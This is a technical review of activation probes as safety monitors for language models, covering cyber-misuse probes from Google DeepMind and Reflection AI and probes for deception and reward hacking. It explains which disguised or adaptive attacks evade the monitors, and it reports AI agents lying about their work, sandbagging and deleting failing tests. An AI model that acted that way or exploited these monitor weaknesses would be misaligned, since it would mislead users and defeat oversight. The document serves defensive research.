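A probe may only be recognising words. The developer can check this by training a simple text classifier on the same labels and comparing its accuracy with the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal state only if it is more accurate than both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a classifier that counted words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the data sets where probes were nearly perfect.

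Prompt length, like the text itself, can reveal an attack. Li and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the text that an agent reads. A classifier that used four numbers, including the increase in prompt length, detected these attacks with an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. Every attack added text to the prompt, but none of the harmless versions did.

For a fair comparison between a probe and a text classifier, both need the same information. *Why2Speak* reports that probes were only modestly better than a text classifier before a model began to reason, and much better afterwards. But the text classifier was given only the prompt, while the later probes used activations influenced by the written reasoning. Some or all of their advantage could come from the reasoning text, which the classifier could also have been given.

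In principle, a text classifier that sees all the text can always match a probe because, as Gao points out, the model computes its activations from that text, so they contain no additional information about the case. In practice, the model has already done computation that a small classifier can't repeat. Adding activations to the text monitor in Gao's audit raised recall at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes conversations and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals, but it did not help for planted instructions.

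Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) tested stopping agents early when a monitor predicted failure. In one setting, an activation probe saved 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used simple features of the agent's behaviour. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a method that forecast an agent's lies from internal states did better than a trained text classifier for three models in development, but worse for a fourth. On fresh data from three of the four models, a single internal readout scored 0.795 and the text classifier scored 0.816. That data contained only 65 lies, so the difference could be chance.

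Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tried to isolate what the original activations add. They trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the internal states from the original conversation, while others used states from the same model after it reread the conversation in a changed form, such as a paraphrase or a transcript pasted into one message. The original states improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The advantage was often larger for questions on which a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour, so an average can hide cases where the original states matter.

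A probe that is only as accurate as a text classifier may still be worth using because it is faster and uses less compute. But the developer should not count it as an independent check on what the model writes, or expect it to detect something that the text conceals.

### A checklist before a flag blocks anything

1. Write down the target, the case, the action and the required error rates, with a date earlier than the first test.
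2. Confirm that no session, user, task or attack template appears in more than one part of the data.
3. Record how many independent harmless cases set the threshold. If there are fewer than the formula requires, do not use the probe as a gate.
4. Report recall and FPR as counts with intervals, such as 38 of 40, and say how many times anyone has used the test set.
5. Give separate results for ordinary traffic, harmless cases that resemble attacks, and each source of harmful cases.
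6. Label a random sample of unflagged exchanges, and plant known harmful cases to measure misses.
7. Have reviewers who can't see the scores check the labels, including some that agree with the probe.
8. Train a text classifier on the same labels, give it all the text the model had processed when the probe produced its score, and compare recall at the same FPR. Add a second baseline that uses only details such as length and position.

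## The evidence on probes for harmful requests

Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have each published detailed tests of probes, built for their own models, that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Attackers' requests resemble defenders' requests. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that attackers' requests also look somewhat like the far more common requests for help with ordinary code.

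### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify users' prompts, but did not test them on the model's replies. Their nine test sets, four harmless and five harmful, all differed in some way from the training data. For instance, the ordinary short prompts used for testing came from a different Google product than those used for training.

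The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, and the miss rate on attacks had a weight of 5. The false positive rate on "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks, had a weight of 2. The data for setting the threshold contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so in practice the threshold minimised:

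50 × FPR on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on attacks

These weights count the FPR ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but because harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones, a single false flag still counts for far less than a single miss. Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as recall rises at least ten times as much as the FPR, so the required likelihood ratio is 10. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that corresponds to a B of about 1,000, meaning that stopping one harmful exchange is worth 1,000 false blocks. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, B would be about 10,000.

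The low weight for hard negatives also reflects an assumption about traffic. If every false flag does equal harm, weights of 50 and 2 suit a service where about one harmless prompt in 26 resembles an attack. They would be wrong for a product that mainly serves security engineers.

For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt. It takes a weighted average of the token scores in each window, with weights learned in training, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and classified it.

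| Test set | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short prompts that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations that resemble attacks | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
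| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe's worst failure is on very long prompts. The selected probe nearly eliminates this failure, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also works. It reduced the share of long attacks that another design missed from 88% to 1.3%, but at 22 times the training cost.

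Disguised requests remain a serious weakness. For the red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests to hide their purpose, and the selected probe missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues describe the set as adaptive, but the final version contains only one rewriting of each request, made without feedback. They also tried a more elaborate method that learned from failed attempts, but it was not significantly more effective. A persistent attacker can still try many rewritings, so the real miss rate could be higher than 42%.

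In the running example, the selected probe would catch about 91 harmful exchanges a day if they all resembled the short attacks. At an FPR of 0.7%, it would also flag about 7,000 harmless ones, giving a PPV of 1.3%. The FPR would have to be about 77 times lower for half the flags to be correct. If the harmful exchanges instead resembled the red-teaming set, the probe would catch about 58 a day, and the PPV would fall to 0.8%. The PPV is poor in both cases, but misses would rise from about 9 a day to 42.

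Blocking could still be worthwhile. The break-even value of B is about 77 with 91 catches and 7,000 false flags, and about 122 with 58 catches. Both are well below the 1,000 that the researchers' weights imply at this base rate.

Another of the probes had an FPR of 0.1% on ordinary short prompts and missed 9.7% of the short attacks. It came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. In the running example, the probe's PPV would be 8.3%. But its FPR on very long prompts was 1.7%, so if one harmless prompt in 20 were that long, its overall FPR would almost double to 0.18%.

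Neither of these two probes is clearly better. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these training runs, the selected design beat AlphaEvolve's on overall weighted test error 51% of the time. A developer who trains either design only once should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

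The ordinary short prompts in the test set were also all about coding, but none of those used to set the threshold were. Coding prompts look more like cyberattacks than most chat does, so the FPR across a general assistant's traffic could be lower than 0.7%.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. A prompt that the probe scores below the lower threshold passes, and one that it scores above the upper threshold counts as harmful. The language model classifies only the prompts in between.

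The selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, because the two make different mistakes. For example, Flash flags twice as many short harmless prompts that resemble attacks as the probe does, but misses half as many disguised attacks. Past a certain point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error again.

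One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending.

The size of the improvement in accuracy is much less certain. The error bars for most of the cascades overlap, and the researchers used the test data to pick the best cascades, which tends to overstate their accuracy. The researchers consider this a minor problem because they varied only one setting. The 8% also comes from data in which attacks are common, so a live service could send quite a different share to the second stage.

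Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use cascades of this kind in production, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). In an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. That is accurate enough for a useful first stage, though a larger classifier did better.

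### Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe

The Iris Cyber Probe monitors whole agent sessions. Alfano and colleagues trained it on activations from Reflection AI's model Beam in 52,387 sessions and tested it on another 6,282, of which 2,828 contained something harmful. The median test session was about 19,000 tokens long.

Two thresholds limited the probe to flagging at most 1% or at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions. At the 5% setting, it caught 94.1% of the harmful test sessions and flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones. At the 1% setting, it caught 80.2% and flagged 0.98%.

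Moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting adds many false flags for each extra catch. In the running example of 100,000 daily sessions, 100 of them harmful, the change would catch about 14 more harmful sessions and flag about 4,460 more harmless ones, or about 320 for each extra catch. The 1% setting produces only about 12 false flags per catch. The developer should therefore choose the 5% setting only if stopping one harmful session matters more than avoiding 320 wrongful interruptions.

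The results behind these averages vary widely between data sources. Gray Swan and Handshake are outside suppliers, and the synthetic sessions came from Reflection's own automated red teaming.

| Source | Sessions | Harmful sessions caught (1% setting) | Harmless sessions flagged (1% setting) | Harmful sessions caught (5% setting) | Harmless sessions flagged (5% setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
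| Synthetic | 2,145 | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 3,277 | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 431 | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 429 | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

At the 1% setting, with one harmful session in 1,000, the PPV would be 31% based on the synthetic results and 5.2% based on the deployment results. A developer who tested only on synthetic sessions would expect about two false flags for each correct one but could get 18. Even the deployment sessions are unlikely to be a random sample of ordinary use, because about 45% of them contained something harmful.

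The labels probably make the probe look better than it is, because they leave out unclear cases. A language model divided each session into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and worked through a fixed set of policy questions about every chunk. Alfano and colleagues kept a label only when all the plausible answers led to the same verdict, and they excluded unclear chunks from both training and testing. Removing borderline blood samples similarly made antibody tests look more sensitive.

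The same labelling process also produced both the training and test labels, so the probe could be scored as correct for repeating that process's mistakes. Alfano and colleagues read some chunks from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the labeller had called harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. They left the labels unchanged, which avoided correcting only the errors that counted against the probe.

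### Catching a session and catching the harm in it

The probe's lead over text classifiers depends on whether detection is measured by chunk or by session. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. For whole sessions, the figures were 94.1% and 92.6%, at similar false positive rates. A monitor catches a session if it flags any one chunk, so it can miss many harmful chunks and still catch most harmful sessions. At the 1% setting, the probe clearly led on sessions too, catching 80.2% against Kimi K3's 64.9%.

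The choice of training labels involves a similar trade-off. Alfano and colleagues trained three pairs of probes. The two probes in each pair differed only in whether the labels were for individual chunks or whole sessions. In every pair, the chunk-labeled probe was much better at locating harmful chunks, and the session-labeled one was slightly better at identifying harmful sessions. A developer who wants to cut off a particular reply therefore needs chunk labels. Session labels may be enough for a gate that sends whole sessions to review, and they take less work to produce.

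A session can also count as caught even though the flag came too late. At the 5% setting, the first flag in the 2,828 harmful sessions came:

- before the first harmful chunk in 279 sessions
- during it in 1,586
- after it in 795
- never in 168.

The probe thus flagged 66% of harmful sessions by the end of the first harmful chunk, and 94% by the end of the session. The 94% figure applies to reviewing accounts afterwards, but recall is closer to 66% for a gate that must stop an agent before it does anything harmful. A late flag may still prevent later steps. Some of the early flags may have been false alarms that happened to fall in harmful sessions.

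### Tests on outside data

Alfano and colleagues kept the same thresholds and ran the probe on SWE-chat, a collection of real people's sessions with coding agents. Of the 3,217 harmless sessions, it flagged 0.09% at the 1% setting and 0.56% at the 5% setting. Both rates are about a tenth of those on the main test set, which contains harmless sessions that are deliberately difficult.

The 0.09% represents three flagged sessions, and the Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 0.03% to 0.27%. The text classifiers flagged between zero and three sessions at the 5% setting, but they judged each session as a whole. The probe could raise a false alarm at every token, and some SWE-chat sessions were about a million tokens long.

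The probe did less well on single requests. On CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta with 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests at the 1% setting and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. The language model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. The likelihood ratio of a flag was about 34 for the probe and 230 for the language model, so the language model's flags have a higher PPV at any base rate. The size of this advantage is uncertain because 0.27% is only two requests. The probe was trained on long agent sessions, and its advantage on them does not extend to every kind of request.

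The last outside test used recorded attacks. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, had tried to make Beam carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 8.27% of its attempts had succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts with the probe running at the 5% setting. Of all attempts, 0.56% succeeded and were still unflagged at the end of the model's turn. Most flags came before the model began its answer, early enough to withhold it.

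The probe reduced the success rate per attempt by about 93%. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Before monitoring, Shade had succeeded at least once with 77 of the 88 behaviours, and with the probe it still had at least one unflagged success with 16 of the 88 (18%).

Shade also had no feedback from the probe, because it had attacked Beam without the probe in place. It therefore had no reason to look for wording that would keep the score low. The replay shows that the probe recognises attacks designed to defeat a different defence. An attacker who notices which attempts the probe blocks and adapts could do much better.

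### OpenAI's and Goodfire's probes

OpenAI published *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, by Makelov, Xu and colleagues, in November 2026. According to Alfano and colleagues' summary, a small neural network processes the activations at each token, and the probe combines the results in a weighted average with a decay term. The weights depend on the activations. OpenAI trained the probe on one label per conversation turn.

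Alfano and colleagues trained a probe with the same kind of weighted average on their own data. At the 1% setting, it caught 71.0% of harmful sessions, compared with 80.2% for Iris, at almost the same false positive rate. At the 5% setting, it caught nearly as many harmful sessions as Iris but flagged 1.6% of the harmless SWE-chat sessions, almost three times as many as Iris did. This comparison suggests that a recurrent network is better suited to long agent sessions than a weighted average. It does not measure the accuracy of OpenAI's probe, which used different training data, labels and activations.

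OpenAI combines probes with other checks in its internal monitoring for misbehaviour by its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers that follow the probes: a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. A false flag from a probe therefore need not lead to more than a second review.

*Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*, by Lubana, Watts and colleagues, describes how to run probes inside the software that serves a large model. The company Goodfire published it in October 2026. Alfano and colleagues note that Goodfire has not released this software openly, which makes its performance harder for outsiders to check. They have themselves published instructions for running Iris with two widely used serving programs.

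Goodfire also sells this kind of technology. The website that carries its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), on probes for a different problem, also advertises a product for language models. A commercial interest does not make a result wrong, and Google and Reflection also have reasons to want their probes to look good. But developers considering buying a monitor should test it on their own traffic, at the threshold they intend to use, before relying on the seller's figures.

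### Three false positive rates that are not interchangeable

An FPR of "about 1%" means something different in the Google and Reflection studies because they set the threshold on different kinds of data. Google set it on ordinary prompts, and the selected probe's FPR was about ten times higher on short prompts that resemble attacks. Reflection set it on difficult sessions, and the FPR was about ten times lower on ordinary coding.

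The overall rate depends on the mix of cases. If q is the share of harmless traffic that resembles an attack, then:

overall FPR = (1 − q) × FPR on ordinary cases + q × FPR on hard cases

Google's selected probe has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.7% on ordinary harmless prompts and 6.7% on hard ones. On a general service where 1% of harmless prompts are hard, its overall FPR is 0.76%. The same probe has an overall FPR of 3.7% on a test set where half of the harmless prompts are hard.

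A probe's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic shows how it will affect most users, and its rate on hard cases shows how often it will interrupt security engineers. The rate on a mixed test set predicts the number of false flags only if the mix matches the developer's traffic.

The next table applies the published rates to the running example, counting exchanges for the Gemini probes and sessions for Iris. Recall was measured on the short attacks for Gemini and on the main test set for Iris.

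| Probe | Harmless cases used to measure the FPR | FPR | Recall | False flags a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, selected probe | Short prompts that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 91.4% | 67,093 | 0.14% |
| Gemini, selected probe | Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 91.4% | 6,999 | 1.3% |
| Gemini, AlphaEvolve probe | Ordinary short prompts | 0.1% | 90.3% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Iris, 5% setting | Main test set | 5.4% | 94.1% | 5,435 | 1.7% |
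| Iris, 5% setting | Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 94.1% | 559 | 14% |
| Iris, 1% setting | Main test set | 0.98% | 80.2% | 979 | 7.6% |
| Iris, 1% setting | Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 80.2% | 93 | 46% |

The Gemini and Iris rows do not show which probe is better. Iris's task is easier in this example, where one session in 1,000 is harmful, compared with one exchange in 10,000 for Gemini. If all the harmful exchanges were in only ten sessions, the PPV in the last row would fall from 46% to about 8%.

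Only the last row comes close to a PPV of 50%, which would require an FPR of 0.08% per session at that row's recall. Its FPR is estimated from the three flagged SWE-chat sessions, so its PPV could be anywhere from about 23% to 72%. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is no higher than 0.08% would take at least 3,700 harmless sessions with none flagged, and SWE-chat doesn't contain that many sessions.

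These results are good enough to justify sending flagged cases to a second check. They would justify blocking only if a missed attack is much worse than a false block, and they fall far short of justifying account suspension on a single flag. Even for a second check, the choice of FPR affects how many reviewers a developer plans for. At the 1% setting, a developer who relied on the SWE-chat rate would expect about 173 flagged sessions a day, which two people could review at five minutes per session. If the harmless traffic instead resembled the main test set, the developer would need 11 people to review about 1,060 flagged sessions a day.

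## The evidence on probes for deception and other misconduct by the model

Deception is harder to label than a request for malware, which a reviewer can usually recognise by reading it. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends, and the text may show neither. A false answer could be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. Confirmed cases from ordinary use are scarce, so most tests either instruct a model to deceive or put it in a scenario that rewards deception. A probe that does well on such a test may have learned to recognise the instruction or the scenario rather than deception.

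### Why the labels are uncertain

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They contrast an opossum that plays dead by reflex with a poker player who bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum, and Anthropic's sleeper agents may be too. A probe that detects this kind of trained reflex may not detect strategic deception.

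Role-play is another source of doubt. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK counts as dishonest. But it also described its posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would most likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. If the model was writing fiction, a probe for deceptive intent should give a low score, and the test would wrongly count that as a miss.

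A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say it was anything else. They think the prompt had changed the model's beliefs about its own identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen would be false but not a lie.

One remedy is to label an answer deceptive only if the model's written reasoning states the intention to deceive. Such labels are fairly reliable for current models, but an answer is wrongly labelled honest whenever the model deceives without writing down its intention. A probe could then get a perfect score by recognising deceptive reasoning in the text. The test would not measure how well the probe detects unwritten deception, and detecting it is the main reason to read activations.

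### A probe trained on instructed deception

Despite these problems, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* that a probe trained on very simple examples could work in much more complicated situations. They tested two training sets on Llama-3.3-70B. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

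In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the contrasting instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as the model's answer in both cases. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers exclude the last five tokens of the answer from its input so that it can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

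The tests were very different from this training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for future monitoring, but judged that this performance was not good enough for a robust defence against deception.

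If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, only about 1% of the flags from a probe with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct. This low positive predictive value supports caution about relying on such a probe.

The 1% false positive rate also comes from easy cases, because ordinary chat contains few honest answers from a model under pressure to lie. It does not show how often the probe would flag a trading bot that admits to using the tip. The AUROCs do compare honest and deceptive responses to such scenarios, but they do not measure the false positive rate at that threshold.

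### Later tests on other kinds of deception

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compared monitors that read only text with monitors that also received a probe's scores. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the paper confirmed significant limitations in probes trained on contrasting instructions, which often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

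Natarajan and colleagues then applied the same training method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten data sets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. They also trained probes with instructions that named a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The table gives five of the ten results.

| What the model does in the test | AUROC of the standard probe | AUROC of the best targeted probe |
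|---|---|---|
| Convinces the user of something false about itself | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Produces disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubles down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforms | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe for each data set after seeing the results. When they instead used a small validation sample to choose one probe for all ten data sets, the mean rose only to 0.721. Targeting a probe does seem to help if the developer knows what kind of deception to expect. In synthetic conversations, the probe trained for the relevant kind of deception beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases.

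These results show that a developer can't assume a published AUROC will hold for another model. They don't directly contradict the results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, since Gemma 2 9B is a much smaller model and produced its own responses.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even larger differences between kinds of lies. They trained a logistic regression on direct false statements and tested it on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. To estimate a rough ceiling, they trained a separate probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, using activations read after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. The recall figures use a threshold of 0.5.

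| Kind of lie | AUROC | Recall | Ceiling AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, as instructed | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denies having dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

At an AUROC of 0.13, the probe mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the score would correct this case but ruin the results for false identities, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect to decide whether to reverse it.

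Differences in style can have the same effect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which covers Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data that collapsed when the writing style changed. After training on a range of styles, the probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training. This is good evidence that narrow training data caused the failure, and a developer can fix it with little effort. However, varying the style does not add new kinds of lies to the training data.

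For a developer, the most important gap is between instructed and uninstructed deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. Probes trained on instructed deception detected uninstructed deception with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on uninstructed cases. Probes trained on uninstructed cases detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Developers should therefore train on uninstructed cases where possible, even though they are harder to collect.

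Timing also matters for a gate. A probe trained on uninstructed deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. It would seldom predict a lie at that point, so a gate would have to run it on the response and interrupt the lie there.

### Misconduct that leaves a record

Researchers can confirm some kinds of misconduct from a record of what the model did. One is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a programming agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

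*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. GPT-5.4 labelled most of them using the final code, the changes to the tests and the results of tests hidden from Qwen3-8B. A human reviewer, with help from a language model, audited 305 attempts and agreed with 97% of the labels.

Jiang and colleagues' best detector adds up three scores from activations and one from simple features of the final files. It caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. When they compared only attempts at the same problem, so that the detector could not succeed by recognising problems that invite cheating, its AUROC was 0.997. But the file features alone reached 0.985, about the same as the best single activation score (0.987). The activations helped most when the agent could not edit the tests, and they could also provide a score before the agent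 finished writing.

The choice of label had a large effect. An attempted shortcut can fail, as when an agent deletes one failing test but still fails another. Detectors trained to recognise only successful shortcuts ranked attempted ones poorly when the agent could edit the tests, with AUROCs from 0.13 to 0.65. A developer who wants to stop the behaviour should label all attempts, including those that fail.

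The prompts in this data set encouraged shortcuts, and about 20% of the test attempts contained one. At that base rate, 96% of the detector's flags would be correct. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, and about 47% of flags would be correct if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. That is far better than for deception in chat, mainly because the shortcuts are more common.

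Recall and FPR might change on new kinds of shortcuts. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, the AUROC for detecting it was only 0.76 to 0.82. In a different programming environment, the AUROC of the activation score they had selected during development fell to 0.634, while another score reached 0.917.

Such results are harder to interpret when the labels are less direct. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Such a classifier can succeed by detecting which model produced the activations, even when the answer contains no reward hacking. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the classifiers' F1 ranged from 0.76 to 1.00 across three small models and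 several mixtures of training data. A developer can't use F1 alone to calculate the PPV at a realistic base rate, because it doesn't determine the FPR.

Some false reports by agents also leave a record. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under some kind of pressure. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own "return label" file, emailed that and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. A report counts as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about what happened, so the classification does not depend on intent.

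Zhang and colleagues then adapted a method from Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues' *Probing the misaligned thinking process of language models* (2026), which uses separate probes for different signs of misaligned reasoning. Their probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only seven of the 37 runs with false claims (18.9%). It caught 21 at a threshold that flagged 2%, and all 37 at one that flagged 5%.

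Those false positive rates are per turn, while recall is per run. Runs average 16 turns, so the 1% setting could flag anywhere from about 1% to 16% of honest runs. The AUROC narrows this range. Recall is at most 18.9% at every stricter threshold, so if this threshold flags a share x of honest runs, the area above the ROC curve is at least x × 81.1%. That area is 1 − 0.979, or 2.1%, so x is at most 2.6%.

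The PPV then depends mostly on which model the developer is monitoring. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave deceptive reports in 24.8% of the runs that the judge could decide. At that base rate, about 71% to 86% of flags would be correct. Claude Opus 5 gave none in 472 runs, so every flag on those runs would have been false. If one run in 1,000 were deceptive, the PPV would be between 0.7% and 1.9%.

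The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed the finished transcripts, rather than activations from the models that wrote the reports. It could detect a report that contradicted the record, but it had no access to anything the original model had left unwritten.

Other models may leave even less in writing. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) tested probes on models that reason in a series of six activation vectors instead of words. In a transfer test, a probe's accuracy at detecting misaligned reasoning was 89.4% at the first step but 58.3%, close to chance, at the last. A gate that checked only the end of the reasoning would miss most of what the probe could detect.

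### Deception or its surroundings

Researchers disagree about whether deception probes detect deception or only things that usually accompany it, such as a role, a topic or an instruction to lie. The training method is a reason for this doubt, because the two classes of training examples differ only in the instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent, but the result is equally consistent with probes that detect an instruction to play a deceptive character.

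An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests a problem of this kind. The model was prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if this meant leaving things out. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when an answer departs from what the role calls for.

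In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes more systematically, including both probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then put the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so the probes could not use the prompt to tell them apart. Many of the eight probes failed this test.

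To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three data sets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, truth conflicts with following instructions. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. In the second, truth conflicts with the likelihood of the answer, and in the third, with a character's beliefs. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

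Whether all these failures matter depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer in the role of a flat-earther as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user sees the same false content whether or not the model is playing a role. Smith and colleagues doubt that such role-play is deception. A developer who wants to use a probe as a gate has to settle on a definition before testing the probe, because a user who asked for a flat-earther character would regard a flag as a mistake.

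There is also good evidence that activations carry some shared signal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe worked in scenarios very different from its training data. Luikham found that the directions in activation space associated with instructed and uninstructed deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 by chance. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that, for Llama-3.1-8B, probes using only a few well-chosen components of the activations did almost as well on three new data sets as probes trained on those data sets. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with instructions, passed all three of their tests.

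An AUROC below 0.5 does not prove the signal is absent either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave models a secret number, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals they are always opposite. On a model that lied to rivals every time, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000.

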